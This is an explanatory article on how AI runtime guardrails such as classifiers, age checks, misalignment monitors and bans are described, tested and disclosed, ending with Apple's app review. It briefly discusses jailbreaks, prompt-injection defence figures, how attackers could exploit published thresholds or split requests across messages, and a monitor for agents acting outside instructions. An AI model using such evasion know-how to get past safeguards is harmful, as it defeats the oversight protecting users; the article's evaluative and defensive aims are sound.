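# Written descriptions of AI runtime guardrails: what makes them adequate, and whether they predict behaviour

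## What runtime guardrails are and who reads descriptions of them

A runtime guardrail is a measure that acts while an AI system is in use to prevent, detect or limit harmful outputs or actions. Examples include a filter that stops a chatbot from answering a request for a bomb recipe, a check on a user's age, and a monitor that halts an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, such as by running code or sending email) when it starts deleting files without being asked. The large chatbot companies run several guardrails at once and describe them in writing to app stores, regulators, auditors, customers and the public. A guardrail description is a written account of this kind, whether the developer publishes it or gives it privately to a reviewer.

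Most people who read descriptions of guardrails never see the guardrails themselves. An app reviewer or an official has to make a decision from some pages of text and perhaps a test account. The text may be false or leave out something important. It may also be a complete and accurate description of a guardrail that works badly, which the reader can't tell from the wording.

People use the word "guardrail" loosely. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) applies it to technical, procedural and ethical boundaries, including limits on training data that developers set before anyone uses the product. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, uses the narrower term "guardrail model" for a classifier that only decides whether content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. The runtime sense falls between these, since it includes human reviewers and account bans but excludes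 the cleaning of training data.

### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a user, who may or may not be a graduate student, asks a chatbot how to get a better yield from a toxin-producing culture. Products handle such requests differently, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their systems to piece together a typical route.

The first checks concern the account. ChatGPT estimates whether the holder is under 18 from signals that, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, may include conversation topics, hours of use and the account's age. An account that looks like a teenager's gets extra limits on content such as graphic violence and romantic roleplay, even if the holder gave an adult's date of birth. OpenAI acknowledges that the predictions are imperfect, and an adult restricted by mistake can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification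 company. The account's record also affects how it is treated. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its September flagship model, describes stricter treatment for accounts the company rates as higher risk and looser treatment for vetted biologists and security researchers.

An input filter then checks the message. The filter can be a blocklist of phrases, but often it is a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. For uploaded images, Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images. OpenAI filters both input and output for ChatGPT Images 2.0, screening the request before the image model receives it and the finished picture before the user sees it. Agents take in more than the user types, so the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape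 of Agentic AI* (2026) includes retrieved tool results and stored memories among the inputs that need checking.

System instructions are text that the developer places before the user's message to tell the model how to behave. They are usually fixed, but Anthropic can add to them during a conversation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system inserts extra instructions that steer the reply. Because a classifier can trigger a milder response than blocking, a description that only mentions "classifiers" leaves readers unsure what happens when one detects a problem.

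The model itself then processes the message. Its developer has trained it to decline certain requests, and it may politely refuse the toxin question at this stage.

If the model begins to answer, output checks run. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out anything on a sensitive topic and pass it to a slower "safety reasoner", a model that places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs a classifier on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. If they suggest harmful content is coming, the text stops appearing on the user's screen while a separate check runs, and then either resumes or ends for good.

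Anthropic used to run separate classifiers on input and output, but replaced them with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own. For example, a reply about food flavourings looks harmless unless it is read with the earlier message in which the user set up "food flavourings" as code for chemical reagents. In tests with human attackers, the single classifier cut successful jailbreaks (attempts to talk a system past its safeguards) by more than half. It also needed 50% more computing, which Anthropic then worked to reduce with a two-stage design. A block doesn't have to mean a refusal. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, detect a request in a restricted field, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

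The exchange may then be logged. Logging doesn't block anything, but it can help reveal misuse that is visible only across many requests. Partly for that reason, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on its most capable models with Fable 5. Human reviewers examine flagged cases. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police.

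These later layers depend on the earlier ones. In its work against child sexual exploitation, OpenAI brings in internal expert reviewers only when a classifier flags potential abuse. A message that the classifier misses reaches a person only in some other way, such as through user reports, which OpenAI also accepts, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

The last guardrails act on the user's account. OpenAI typically responds to ordinary problem content in ChatGPT by warning the user or blocking the reply, and it reserves bans for egregious behaviour. Users can appeal.

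### What counts as runtime

Nearly everything on this route acts at runtime, though at different moments. An input filter can stop the toxin question before the model processes it. A ban comes after the answer, so it protects only against the user's next question. OpenAI's misalignment monitor, which looks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions, runs alongside the agent and can pause it, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. That delay matters when the agent can delete a database. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), citing work by Huang and colleagues, notes that intervening before an action is often safer than filtering afterwards, because some harms are irreversible.

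Trained refusals are a borderline case of runtime guardrails, because the refusal happens during the conversation but the training that produced it finished before launch. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates safety training from runtime guardrails, which are built around the model, because training makes a violation less likely but cannot rule it out. Another practical test is whether the developer can remove the measure without changing the model. Anthropic has done this with its classifiers. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one underlying model, and Anthropic lifts some of the safeguards on Mythos for approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for those models. Trained refusals fail this test, although anyone who can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) may be able to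 erase them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of governance mechanisms that act when a model is in use, finds that fine-tuning removes the enforcement measures inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist.

Trained behaviour and runtime guardrails are harder to distinguish in Astra. OpenAI trained it with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which the company can switch on at runtime for accounts it considers higher risk.

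The label a developer picks probably matters less than whether the description separates trained refusals from other safeguards, because the evidence for them is different. OpenAI ran its main safety evaluations of Astra, including its standard jailbreak tests, on the model without the production safeguards, so those scores measure the refusals alone. A reader who takes them as scores for the whole product will misjudge its safety, most likely by underrating it. Readers could also overrate a model's safety if its developer quotes a result for the full system and then sells the model to other companies without those safeguards.

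### The guardrail, the description and the evidence

A guardrail, its description and the evidence about whether it works can each change without the others changing. The guardrail is what operates at runtime, such as software, a threshold or a team of reviewers on shift. The description is text about the guardrail. The evidence is anything that bears on whether the guardrail works, such as test results, incident logs or an auditor's samples.

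For example, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it wrote that the model would hand over most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and admitted that this was broader than it wanted. By early August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work (work with both legitimate and harmful applications) such as virology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). There is no reason to think the June description was false when Anthropic published it, but it was out of date two months later because the company had replaced the guardrail with a much narrower one.

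Evidence can also be real without answering the reader's question. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. This figure shows that enforcement happens on a large scale, but not how many abusive accounts stayed active or how many banned users had done nothing wrong. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* discusses a technique for proving that a guardrail ran, and points out that such a proof does not establish safety. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, ask anyone who offers an assurance to separate proved guarantees from measured reliability and from untested expectation. By that standard, "we use advanced classifiers to block harmful content" is an untested expectation, even if the classifiers exist.

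Auditors have long distinguished between how a control is designed and whether it works in practice. For example, an architect specifies a door that resists fire for thirty minutes and closes by itself, and the builder installs it. An inspector who compares the drawings with the door's label finds everything in order. If someone then wedges the door open for months in warm weather, the label still matches the drawings, but the door won't close in a fire.

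A guardrail's design is what it should do and how it should do it. Its operating effectiveness is whether it worked as designed over a stated period of real use. The door's design is sound, but its operating effectiveness over the summer was nil, which the inspector could not have learned from the drawings or from a single visit in March. A door can also operate as designed and still fail because the design is poor. If the architect specified thin plywood, the door will burn through in minutes even if nobody ever props it open. In an AI product, the equivalent of the wedge might be a threshold that an engineer relaxed after complaints, or a review queue with no staff at weekends. Descriptions mostly cover design, although much of what readers want to know is about operation.

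### Words for how well a guardrail works

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a guardrail fails to stop. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly stops. Neither figure is much use without the other, because a filter can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by blocking nothing. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The figures for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. So Astra missed less but raised more false alarms, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss does. SecureBio had also cautioned when it tested the earlier model that answers which escape refusal vary a good deal in how dangerous they are.

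Better engineering cannot bring both rates to zero for every policy. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model able to produce any text at all, an error-free filter exists only if some algorithm can decide for every possible text whether the policy forbids it. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for an idealised policy that depends on whether a statement is true or on what a program does when it runs. They note that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error, so a filter can still be accurate enough in ordinary use. They also show that a monitor that sees every action of a running program, and can stop each one, can enforce a ban on named actions exactly. A promise that an agent will never call a certain command is therefore more credible than a promise that a chatbot will never write anything harmful.

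Coverage is the range of harms, languages, media, user groups and product versions to which a guardrail applies. Gaps are easy to miss because the guardrail may work well where it does apply. OpenAI's misalignment monitor covers Astra in ChatGPT and in the coding product Codex, but not in Chat Completions, one of the interfaces through which other companies' software calls the model. OpenAI discloses this gap and says it exists because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time through that interface.

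Residual risk is the risk that remains when all guardrails are in place. Extra layers reduce it only to the extent that they miss different things, which is why OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. No frontier developer seems to claim that its residual risk is zero. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak (a single technique that works across many forbidden requests) was likely impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

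### The documents and their readers

Developers describe the same guardrail differently to different people, sometimes for good reason. In the safeguards chapter of the Astra card, OpenAI summarises an internal Safeguards Report for the public, leaving out details that could help attackers. OpenAI's leadership had the internal report when it decided to launch. An app store reviewer may need much less detail. Google's *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* suggests filters and classifiers on inputs and outputs as one way for developers to keep their apps within the rules.

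| Document | Who reads it | Public? | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store review notes, which a developer attaches when submitting an app | App reviewers at the store | No | Whether the store accepts the app |
| Technical documentation, the file that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems | National authorities, and in some cases an outside assessor | No; authorities can request it | Whether the system complies with the Act |
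| Model Report, a safety report under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The EU AI Office | No | Whether the developer is managing severe risks acceptably |
| System card, a report on a model as deployed | Researchers, journalists, business customers | Yes | Whether to rely on the model, and what to test independently |
| Published protocol, such as a companion chatbot's procedure for users who mention suicide | Users, parents, state officials | Yes | Whether to use the service, and whether the operator meets its legal duty |
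| Audit report | Business customers and their security staff | Usually only under a confidentiality agreement | Whether to buy or keep using the product |
| Public announcement | Customers, the press, consumer protection agencies | Yes | Whether to adopt the product, and later whether the company misled anyone |

The private documents can include thresholds, known weaknesses and test methods that would be unwise to publish, but few people can contradict the claims in them. Any user who finds a counterexample can dispute a system card or an announcement, provided the developer's claims are specific enough to be proved wrong.

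## What a description must say to be testable

An adequate description gives its intended readers the information they need to make their decisions, and it can be shown to be false if it is false. Suppose the developer of a homework chatbot writes, "We use advanced filters to block harmful content." This may be true, but it meets neither requirement, and nothing that happens later could contradict it. If the chatbot explains to a fourteen-year-old how to build a pipe bomb, the developer can answer that the filters exist and usually work, and if it recommends a starvation diet, that "harmful" never meant diets.

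The way to repair it is to add facts that someone could check. The table does this for the homework chatbot, with invented details.

| Element | What the developer might write | False claim it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Harm targeted | The filter blocks instructions for making weapons or explosives. | "Students are safe from harmful content", when nothing deals with diets or self-harm |
| Where it acts | It reads each finished answer, together with the question, before the student sees it. | "Nothing dangerous reaches the screen", when the filter only scans logs overnight |
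| Decision rule | It withholds answers that a classifier scores above 0.8 out of 1. Answers from 0.5 to 0.8 appear, and a reviewer reads them within a day. | "We block it", when the filter mostly flags it |
| Coverage | English and Spanish text, on the website and in the phone app. It does not read uploaded photos. | "Every student gets the same protection" |
| Miss and false alarm rates, with test conditions | In our August test it missed 40 of 1,000 harmful requests and blocked 30 of 3,000 ordinary chemistry questions. | "It hardly ever fails and never gets in the way of homework" |
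| Known failures | It often misses requests that a student spreads over several messages. | "We know of no way round it" |
| Who may change it or switch it off | Two safety managers can change the threshold. Schools cannot switch the filter off. | "It is always on", when sales staff can disable it for a large customer |
| Response to failure | We fix confirmed failures within ten days and log every fix. | "We act quickly on reports" |
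| Date and version | This describes version 3.2 of the filter, as of 1 September 2026. | "These are our current results", when the test used an older filter |

The decision rule, which sets what counts as a block, can change a result greatly. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives figures for a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The defence can deny a request outright or refer it to a human reviewer. If a referral counts as a block, the defence caught 94.77% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 11.70% of harmless requests. If only a denial counts, it caught 0.80% and wrongly stopped 1.51% in the same run. A developer could quote the 94.77% next to the 1.51%, and each figure would be correct under its own rule, but no single rule produces both. Neither pair of figures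 shows that reviewers would have to look at 68.5% of all traffic. The paper's simple remedy is to publish how many requests ended in each outcome, along with the error rates.

An overall rate can also hide where the failures are. In that run, 129 of the 182 missed attacks belonged to a single category, which the paper labels semantic attacks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends reporting results for each category of risk, along with false alarm rates on benign prompts. It also recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model, since the guardrails can differ, as Astra's do. A homework chatbot sold to both families and school districts might need two descriptions.

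### The UK AI Security Institute's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation* in February 2025. It sets out a five-step process for developers, and most of the elements in the table fit into that process. A template turns the steps into a list of questions to answer. AISI had listed no replacement by November 2026.

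In the first step, the developer states what its safeguards must achieve. AISI suggests starting from the company's usage policy and turning each rule for users into a requirement on the product. For example, if the policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. Breaking the policy is the user's fault, but if a user gets round the safeguards, the developer has missed its own requirement, which makes the requirement testable.

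AISI also asks the developer to name the people it is defending against and the assumptions it is making, which can narrow a claim a good deal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which has AISI staff among its co-authors, applies the five steps to an imaginary AI assistant. Its threat actor is a "novice" with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A trained chemist who got round the safeguards in an afternoon would not refute a claim about novices, so someone deciding whether to rely on the product would want to know that the claim covers only novices.

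The second step is a plan that lists and describes the safeguards. AISI sorts them by purpose. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the product, access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the scope. Clymer and colleagues give a worked plan in a short table, and some of its entries are easier to check than others. In one entry, the developer retrains its classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, which an auditor could compare with the update logs. In another, it suspends accounts that "repeatedly" make suspicious requests, but the entry gives no number, so almost any record of suspensions would fit.

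Next, the developer documents evidence that the safeguards work. It might hire a red team (people who try to defeat the safeguards), run a fixed set of test prompts, or use software that searches for weaknesses. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of this evidence or assess the developer's.

In the fourth step, the developer plans when and how to test again, since a safeguard that was strong at launch can weaken as people discover new jailbreaks. In February 2026, for example, AISI itself introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a developer's evidence from 2025 is the number of hours human attackers needed to get past a safeguard, it may now be badly out of date.

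Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan for retesting are enough, and writes down why. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and in publishing it, redacted if necessary.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI similarly requires its internal Safeguards Reports to cover the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limitations.

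AISI wrote the five steps for misuse, where somebody is trying to extract something harmful, so they suit some guardrails better than others. A companion chatbot's suicide protocol is meant to protect users, such as a teenager who says she wants to die, so its developer has to name those users instead of threat actors. AISI's outline of the steps also leaves out false alarms, the exact decision rule and who can switch a safeguard off. For an ordinary app, these may matter as much as resistance to skilled attackers.

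Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a real description that follows much the same order. It covers guardrails against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic identifies the expected attackers as people with a basic scientific education who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and says that protection is weaker against anyone who needs only a little help. It discloses that some vetted customers use models without the real-time classifiers. It also says that a repair can often take one to ten days if it involves adjusting a classifier, while a new kind of defence takes weeks to months. The word "often" makes the one-to-ten-day figure hard to contradict. The time taken for each of the last ten repairs would be better evidence.

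The report's strongest test result comes from a public challenge that used earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed. In the challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, which took them about 50 hours on average. Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers and set a lower target for false alarms, so it cautioned that the deployed system might be less robust. A reader who saw the 50-hour figure without the version tested would naturally assume that it applied to the deployed system.

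Anthropic's requirement itself is harder to test. The company committed to putting "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely paths to harm, and said it could not yet quantify the risk with confidence. That may well be right, but readers can then disagree about whether 50 hours is significant without either side being wrong about a fact. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI asks which measurements developers should use to address this problem and what thresholds they should set. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating how much time the safeguards add to an attack, and then how many attackers would give up as a result. They call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Still, a developer that commits to a threshold before the test has made a claim that the test can refute.

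### What the numbers can support

A catch rate reported without the size of the test is nearly as vague as the phrase "advanced filters". In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Deterministic AI Safety Governor for iOS*, an app developer describes a filter that checks every prompt before it reaches the model, looking for jailbreak patterns and language associated with self-harm, among other things. The developer reports a catch rate of 96% on adversarial prompts across 847 test cases, with no false positives on benign prompts.

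If all 847 cases were attacks, the filter caught about 813 and missed about 34. The 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate, a standard margin of error for a proportion, runs from 94.4% to 97.1%, so the miss rate is plausibly anywhere from 2.9% to 5.6%. But it is unclear from the post whether the 847 cases include the benign prompts. If only 200 of the cases were attacks, the interval would widen, running from 92.3% to 98%.

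The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn. If the developer wrote the cases while tuning the filter, the catch rate on other people's prompts could be far lower. The post describes the filter as deterministic (the same input always gives the same result), and its code is public. Anyone who also had the list of test cases could therefore repeat the test exactly, but that would not show how well the filter handles prompts the developer never thought of.

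The claim of zero false alarms is weaker, because the post doesn't say how many harmless prompts the developer tried. If the filter's true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* harmless prompts without a false alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result. With no false alarms in 30 harmless prompts, the true rate could still be about 10%. With none in 300 it could be about 1%, and with none in 3,000 about 0.1%.

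*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) shows how to report a result of zero false alarms properly. It presents a scanner that looks for malicious code in "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. The scanner raised false alarms on 0 of 270 harmless skills, which the paper reports with a 95% interval from 0% to 1.4%. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 1.1%, so the Wilson method used in the paper is slightly more cautious. The paper adds that the result depends on how the harmless examples were made, because a generator had produced them to contain nothing malicious. Real harmless examples can look more suspicious. For the homework chatbot, 3,000 questions about oxidising agents would test for false alarms much better than 3,000 questions about the French Revolution.

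Test conditions also include the configuration that was tested. SecureBio, which tested Astra, evaluates models as close as possible to their released form, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters, to learn what the model could do if someone got past them. It discloses which configuration it used for each result and says publicly if its access was inadequate. A developer that tests its own product could disclose this information in two sentences.

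#### A million messages

Even accurate error rates can mislead a reader who doesn't know how common harmful messages are. If a chatbot receives a million messages, of which 0.1% are harmful, a filter with a 4% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate will flag 960 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones. About 91% of the messages it flags will be harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
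| Harmful messages | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The filter misses 40 harmful messages and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones. Only 960 of its 10,950 flags are correct, or under 9%. If flags go to human reviewers, they will mostly see harmless messages, and if flags lead to bans, the developer will mostly ban people who did nothing wrong.

On a test set that was half harmful and half harmless, about 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct. A developer that writes "99% of the content we block is harmful" may therefore be quoting an accurate figure from a test with a much higher share of harmful content than real use. To get even half of its flags right on the million messages, the filter would need a false alarm rate of just under 0.1%. By the 3/*n* rule, a developer would need to test more than 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false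 alarm to show that.

The miss rate can mislead because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of getting through within 17 attempts and an 87% chance within 50. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that blocks a request may block every rewording of it, but an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than these odds. For a guardrail against determined people, the hours of skilled effort needed to get past it are therefore a more useful measure than the share of a fixed list of attempts it stops. The miss rate is probably fine for a guardrail that protects teenagers from stumbling on harmful material.

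#### Two layers

Developers often say that they use several layers, but the combined miss rate depends on how often the layers miss the same messages. Suppose the chatbot has two filters, each of which misses 4% of harmful messages. If the filters fail independently, so that a message missed by the first is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second, the pair misses 4% of 4%, or 0.16%. That is one or two of the thousand harmful messages above. If the second filter catches half of what the first one misses, the pair misses 2%, or 20 messages. If both filters miss the same messages, the pair still misses 4%, or 40 messages.

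Two filters may miss the same prompts because they learned from the same examples, or because neither saw much Welsh. A developer can also get the combined miss rate below 0.16% by building the second filter to catch what the first one misses. The only way to find the actual rate is to run the harmful prompts through both filters and count how many pass. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports testing safeguards both separately and together, because separate tests locate a weak component and combined tests can reveal weaknesses that appear only when sound components interact. In a small pilot, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) found that the same attack scenario got past both a single defensive layer and a combination of layers.

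Extra layers can also increase false alarms. If either filter can block a message, and each has a 1% false alarm rate, the pair will wrongly block between 1% and 2% of harmless messages. For the million messages, that could mean nearly 20,000 false alarms instead of 9,990. A developer that claims the benefit of two layers should also report their combined false alarm rate.

### How much to publish

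A description detailed enough to test may also help people who want to defeat the guardrail. Someone who knows that the homework chatbot withholds answers scoring above 0.8 could aim for 0.79. An attacker who reads that the filter often misses requests spread over several messages will send theirs that way. Anthropic, for example, redacts its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, a document of safety goals, partly to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections.

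However, secrecy protects only details that are hard to discover by trial. Anyone with a phone can find out in a minute whether a filter checks photos or works in Spanish. Hiding those facts barely slows an attacker, but it misleads a parent who assumes that photos are covered. An exact threshold or the wording of a classifier's instructions would take an attacker much longer to reconstruct, and few ordinary readers need either.

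Before publishing a description, developers can also measure part of the risk. Clymer and colleagues say a red team should know at least as much about the safeguards as real attackers will. If a company plans to publish a description at launch, its testers should have it when they attack the product, so that their results reflect any help it gives. If testers who have read it get through much faster than testers who haven't, the description gives away too much.

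Some doubt that developers withhold details mainly because publishing them would be dangerous. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI examines a related case, the tests AI companies use to judge whether their models could help make biological weapons. It finds the methods and results of many of these tests very opaque. Epoch AI accepts that the companies may want to keep hazardous information from spreading, but thinks this is unlikely to be the full story. Anthropic gives protecting intellectual property as another reason for redacting its roadmap, and AISI accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive. Readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether the text was withheld for safety or commercial reasons.

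The usual compromise is tiered disclosure, in which the developer publishes one version and gives fuller ones to people who need them and can keep them private. In its second step, AISI says that developers need not share every detail with every party. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must mark where it has removed material from its public Risk Reports. It must give the full text to at least 200 employees, and where the policy calls for external review, at least one outside reviewer must evaluate every part of that text.

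The marks are useful because readers can see that something is missing and ask why. But the policy lets different outsiders review different parts, so perhaps no outsider reads the whole. They could all miss a weakness that shows only when someone compares the access rules in one chapter with the test results in another. The same update narrowed the internal audience, which had been all staff with regular clearance.

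Tiering also depends on a reliable way to reach the people in the upper tiers. When Anthropic released Fable to the public, some US officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, they raised their concerns informally because no established process existed. A confidential description would have helped them only if specific people had been responsible for sending and reading it.

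Developers can publish most of the elements in the table with little risk. An attacker could learn almost all there is to know about the kind of harm, the general place where the guardrail acts, the languages and media it covers, and its date and version from a few minutes of use. Overall miss and false alarm rates, with the number of prompts behind them, are also safe to publish because, like a lock's burglary rating, they indicate how hard the guardrail is to defeat without revealing how to defeat it. Developers can name the roles allowed to switch a guardrail off without naming the employees, who might otherwise become targets for bribery or impersonation.

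Companies can also publish how they respond to failures and where to report one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have backed public programmes for reporting ways to bypass AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They warned that sorting the reports can take a lot of work, and that a company needs sound basic security first. A company's promise to fix confirmed failures within ten days is more credible if it has staff to read the reports.

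The exact threshold, the test prompts and the working details of any unrepaired failure belong in the confidential version. Whether to publish results for each category of harm is harder to decide. GovAI wants them public for biological risks so that outsiders can compare companies, but an attacker could also use a table of miss rates to choose which category to try first. A developer could publish only the categories where the guardrail performs well enough and give reviewers the rest, though readers would soon infer that the missing categories were weak. It may work better for the developer to tell reviewers about a weak category at once, and tell the public when it has fixed the weakness or a set period has passed, whichever comes first.

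## How app stores judge guardrail descriptions

Unlike most readers of guardrail descriptions, app reviewers get the product along with the text. If the developer of the homework chatbot submits it to Apple's App Store, an Apple employee can read the notes about the filter, log in, and ask for pipe bomb instructions. Apple can then reject the app. A rejection keeps the app off iPhones except in a few markets, such as the EU and Japan, where Apple permits other app marketplaces. The developer can still offer the same chatbot as a website.

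### What developers send to Apple

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require developers to submit the finished app, the text for its store page, answers to a questionnaire that determines its age rating, and private notes for the reviewer. If users need an account, the developer must supply a working login or, with Apple's prior approval, a demo mode that shows every feature. The app's servers must be running during the review. This matters a lot for a chatbot, because the model and most of its guardrails usually run on those servers and not on the phone.

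Guideline 2.3.1(a) is the closest thing Apple has to a general standard for descriptions. It bans hidden and undocumented features and requires developers to describe every new feature and product change "with specificity" in the review notes. Apple adds that "generic descriptions will be rejected". The reviewer must also be able to reach the new feature. So "we have improved safety" should fail. A developer would do better to write that a classifier now checks each finished answer in English and Spanish, and that the reviewer can see it work by logging in and asking how to make a pipe bomb.

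That note would still leave out how often the classifier misses. Under 2.3.1(a), Apple asks developers to say specifically what an app does, but not how well it does it. The notes also accompany a submission, and a developer can swap the model or relax a threshold on its own servers without submitting anything.

Apple's guideline 1.2 requires apps that carry user-posted content to filter objectionable material, let users report offensive content and get a timely response, block abusive users, and publish contact details. Apple wrote these requirements with social apps in mind, but guideline 4.7 applies the first three to chatbots and other add-on software that an app offers without building it into the app file. Guideline 4.7 also makes the app's developer responsible for what those chatbots do. If a chatbot exceeds the app's age rating, the developer must restrict access to it by "verified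 or declared age", though a child may be able to declare a false age.

These rules require a filter but don't specify a maximum miss rate or which languages it must cover, so a list of twenty banned words would arguably count as a method for filtering objectionable material. Apple can still reject or remove an app with a weak filter, because guideline 1.1 bans offensive content itself. Apple borrows a Supreme Court justice's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it", to describe how it judges whether content is over the line. This means that someone at Apple has to see the content before the company can act on it.

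Apple has a stricter rule for medical apps. Under guideline 1.4.1, developers who claim accuracy for a health measurement must disclose their data and methodology, and Apple rejects the app if it cannot validate them. For example, Apple does not permit apps that claim to measure blood pressure using only the phone's sensors. An equivalent rule for guardrails would require a developer who claimed to catch 96% of adversarial prompts to hand over the test set, but Apple has no such rule. The closest it has are guideline 2.3.7, which bars "unverifiable product claims" from an app's subtitle, and the general ban on misleading marketing, which would presumably cover a developer who advertised a filter that did not exist.

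The age rating depends on the developer's own answers to a questionnaire. Apple requires honest answers because parental controls rely on the rating, and warns that a wrong rating could trigger an inquiry from government regulators. Since a revision in 2025, the questionnaire has covered in-app controls, such as parental controls and age checks, and Apple has told developers to include AI assistants and chatbots when they state how often sensitive content appears. A game developer can count the violent scenes in the script. For a chatbot, the frequency depends on what users ask and how much the filter misses, so the developer can't answer accurately without testing it. In effect, developers have to give a rough miss rate, though few may read the questionnaire that way.

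### What a reviewer can find out in a few minutes

The most detailed public figures on Apple's reviewers come from a letter to two members of Congress. Apple (2021) wrote that hundreds of full-time employees handled more than 100,000 submissions a week. If the team had 500 people, each would have had about 200 submissions a week, or about 12 minutes for each one in a 40-hour week. Software also screened for signs of malware, privacy problems and sanctions violations. Apple reviewed about half of all apps within 24 hours and the vast majority within 48.

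In twelve minutes, a reviewer can check whether the app has a report button and whether it asks for the user's age. The reviewer can also try some harmful requests, but so short a test reliably catches only very bad filters, and a mediocre one has a good chance of passing. Suppose the reviewer tries 20 harmful requests on the homework chatbot, whose filter misses 4%. If each request is an independent draw, there is a 44% chance that the filter stops all 20. With a filter ten times better, the chance is 92%, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two. If a filter misses 80%, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the first two requests gets through.

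When something is missing, the reviewer can send the app back for more information. The app developer Pike describes this in *Information Needed* as a common provisional rejection that developers usually don't expect. A full rejection includes the guideline the app breaks and the reasons. The developer can revise the app or appeal to Apple's App Review Board, whose investigators review the app's history and uphold or reverse the decision. An Executive Review Board of experts and senior staff may take cases that could set a precedent.

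Most rejections are temporary. In 2021 Apple was rejecting about 40% of submissions, mainly for bugs and crashes, and about 80% of the rejected apps got in after their developers made the required changes. In 2020 it rejected about 30,000 apps under guideline 1.2 or the related ban on discriminatory and mean-spirited content, and eventually approved most of them. A poor submission usually leads to a delay. Apple reserves expulsion from its developer programme for egregious or repeated offences and for developers who try to trick the review process.

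Apple can also review an app again after approval if customers complain or the press reports a problem. For guardrails, this later review may matter more than the initial one because it starts from evidence gathered in real use.

### Compliance plans

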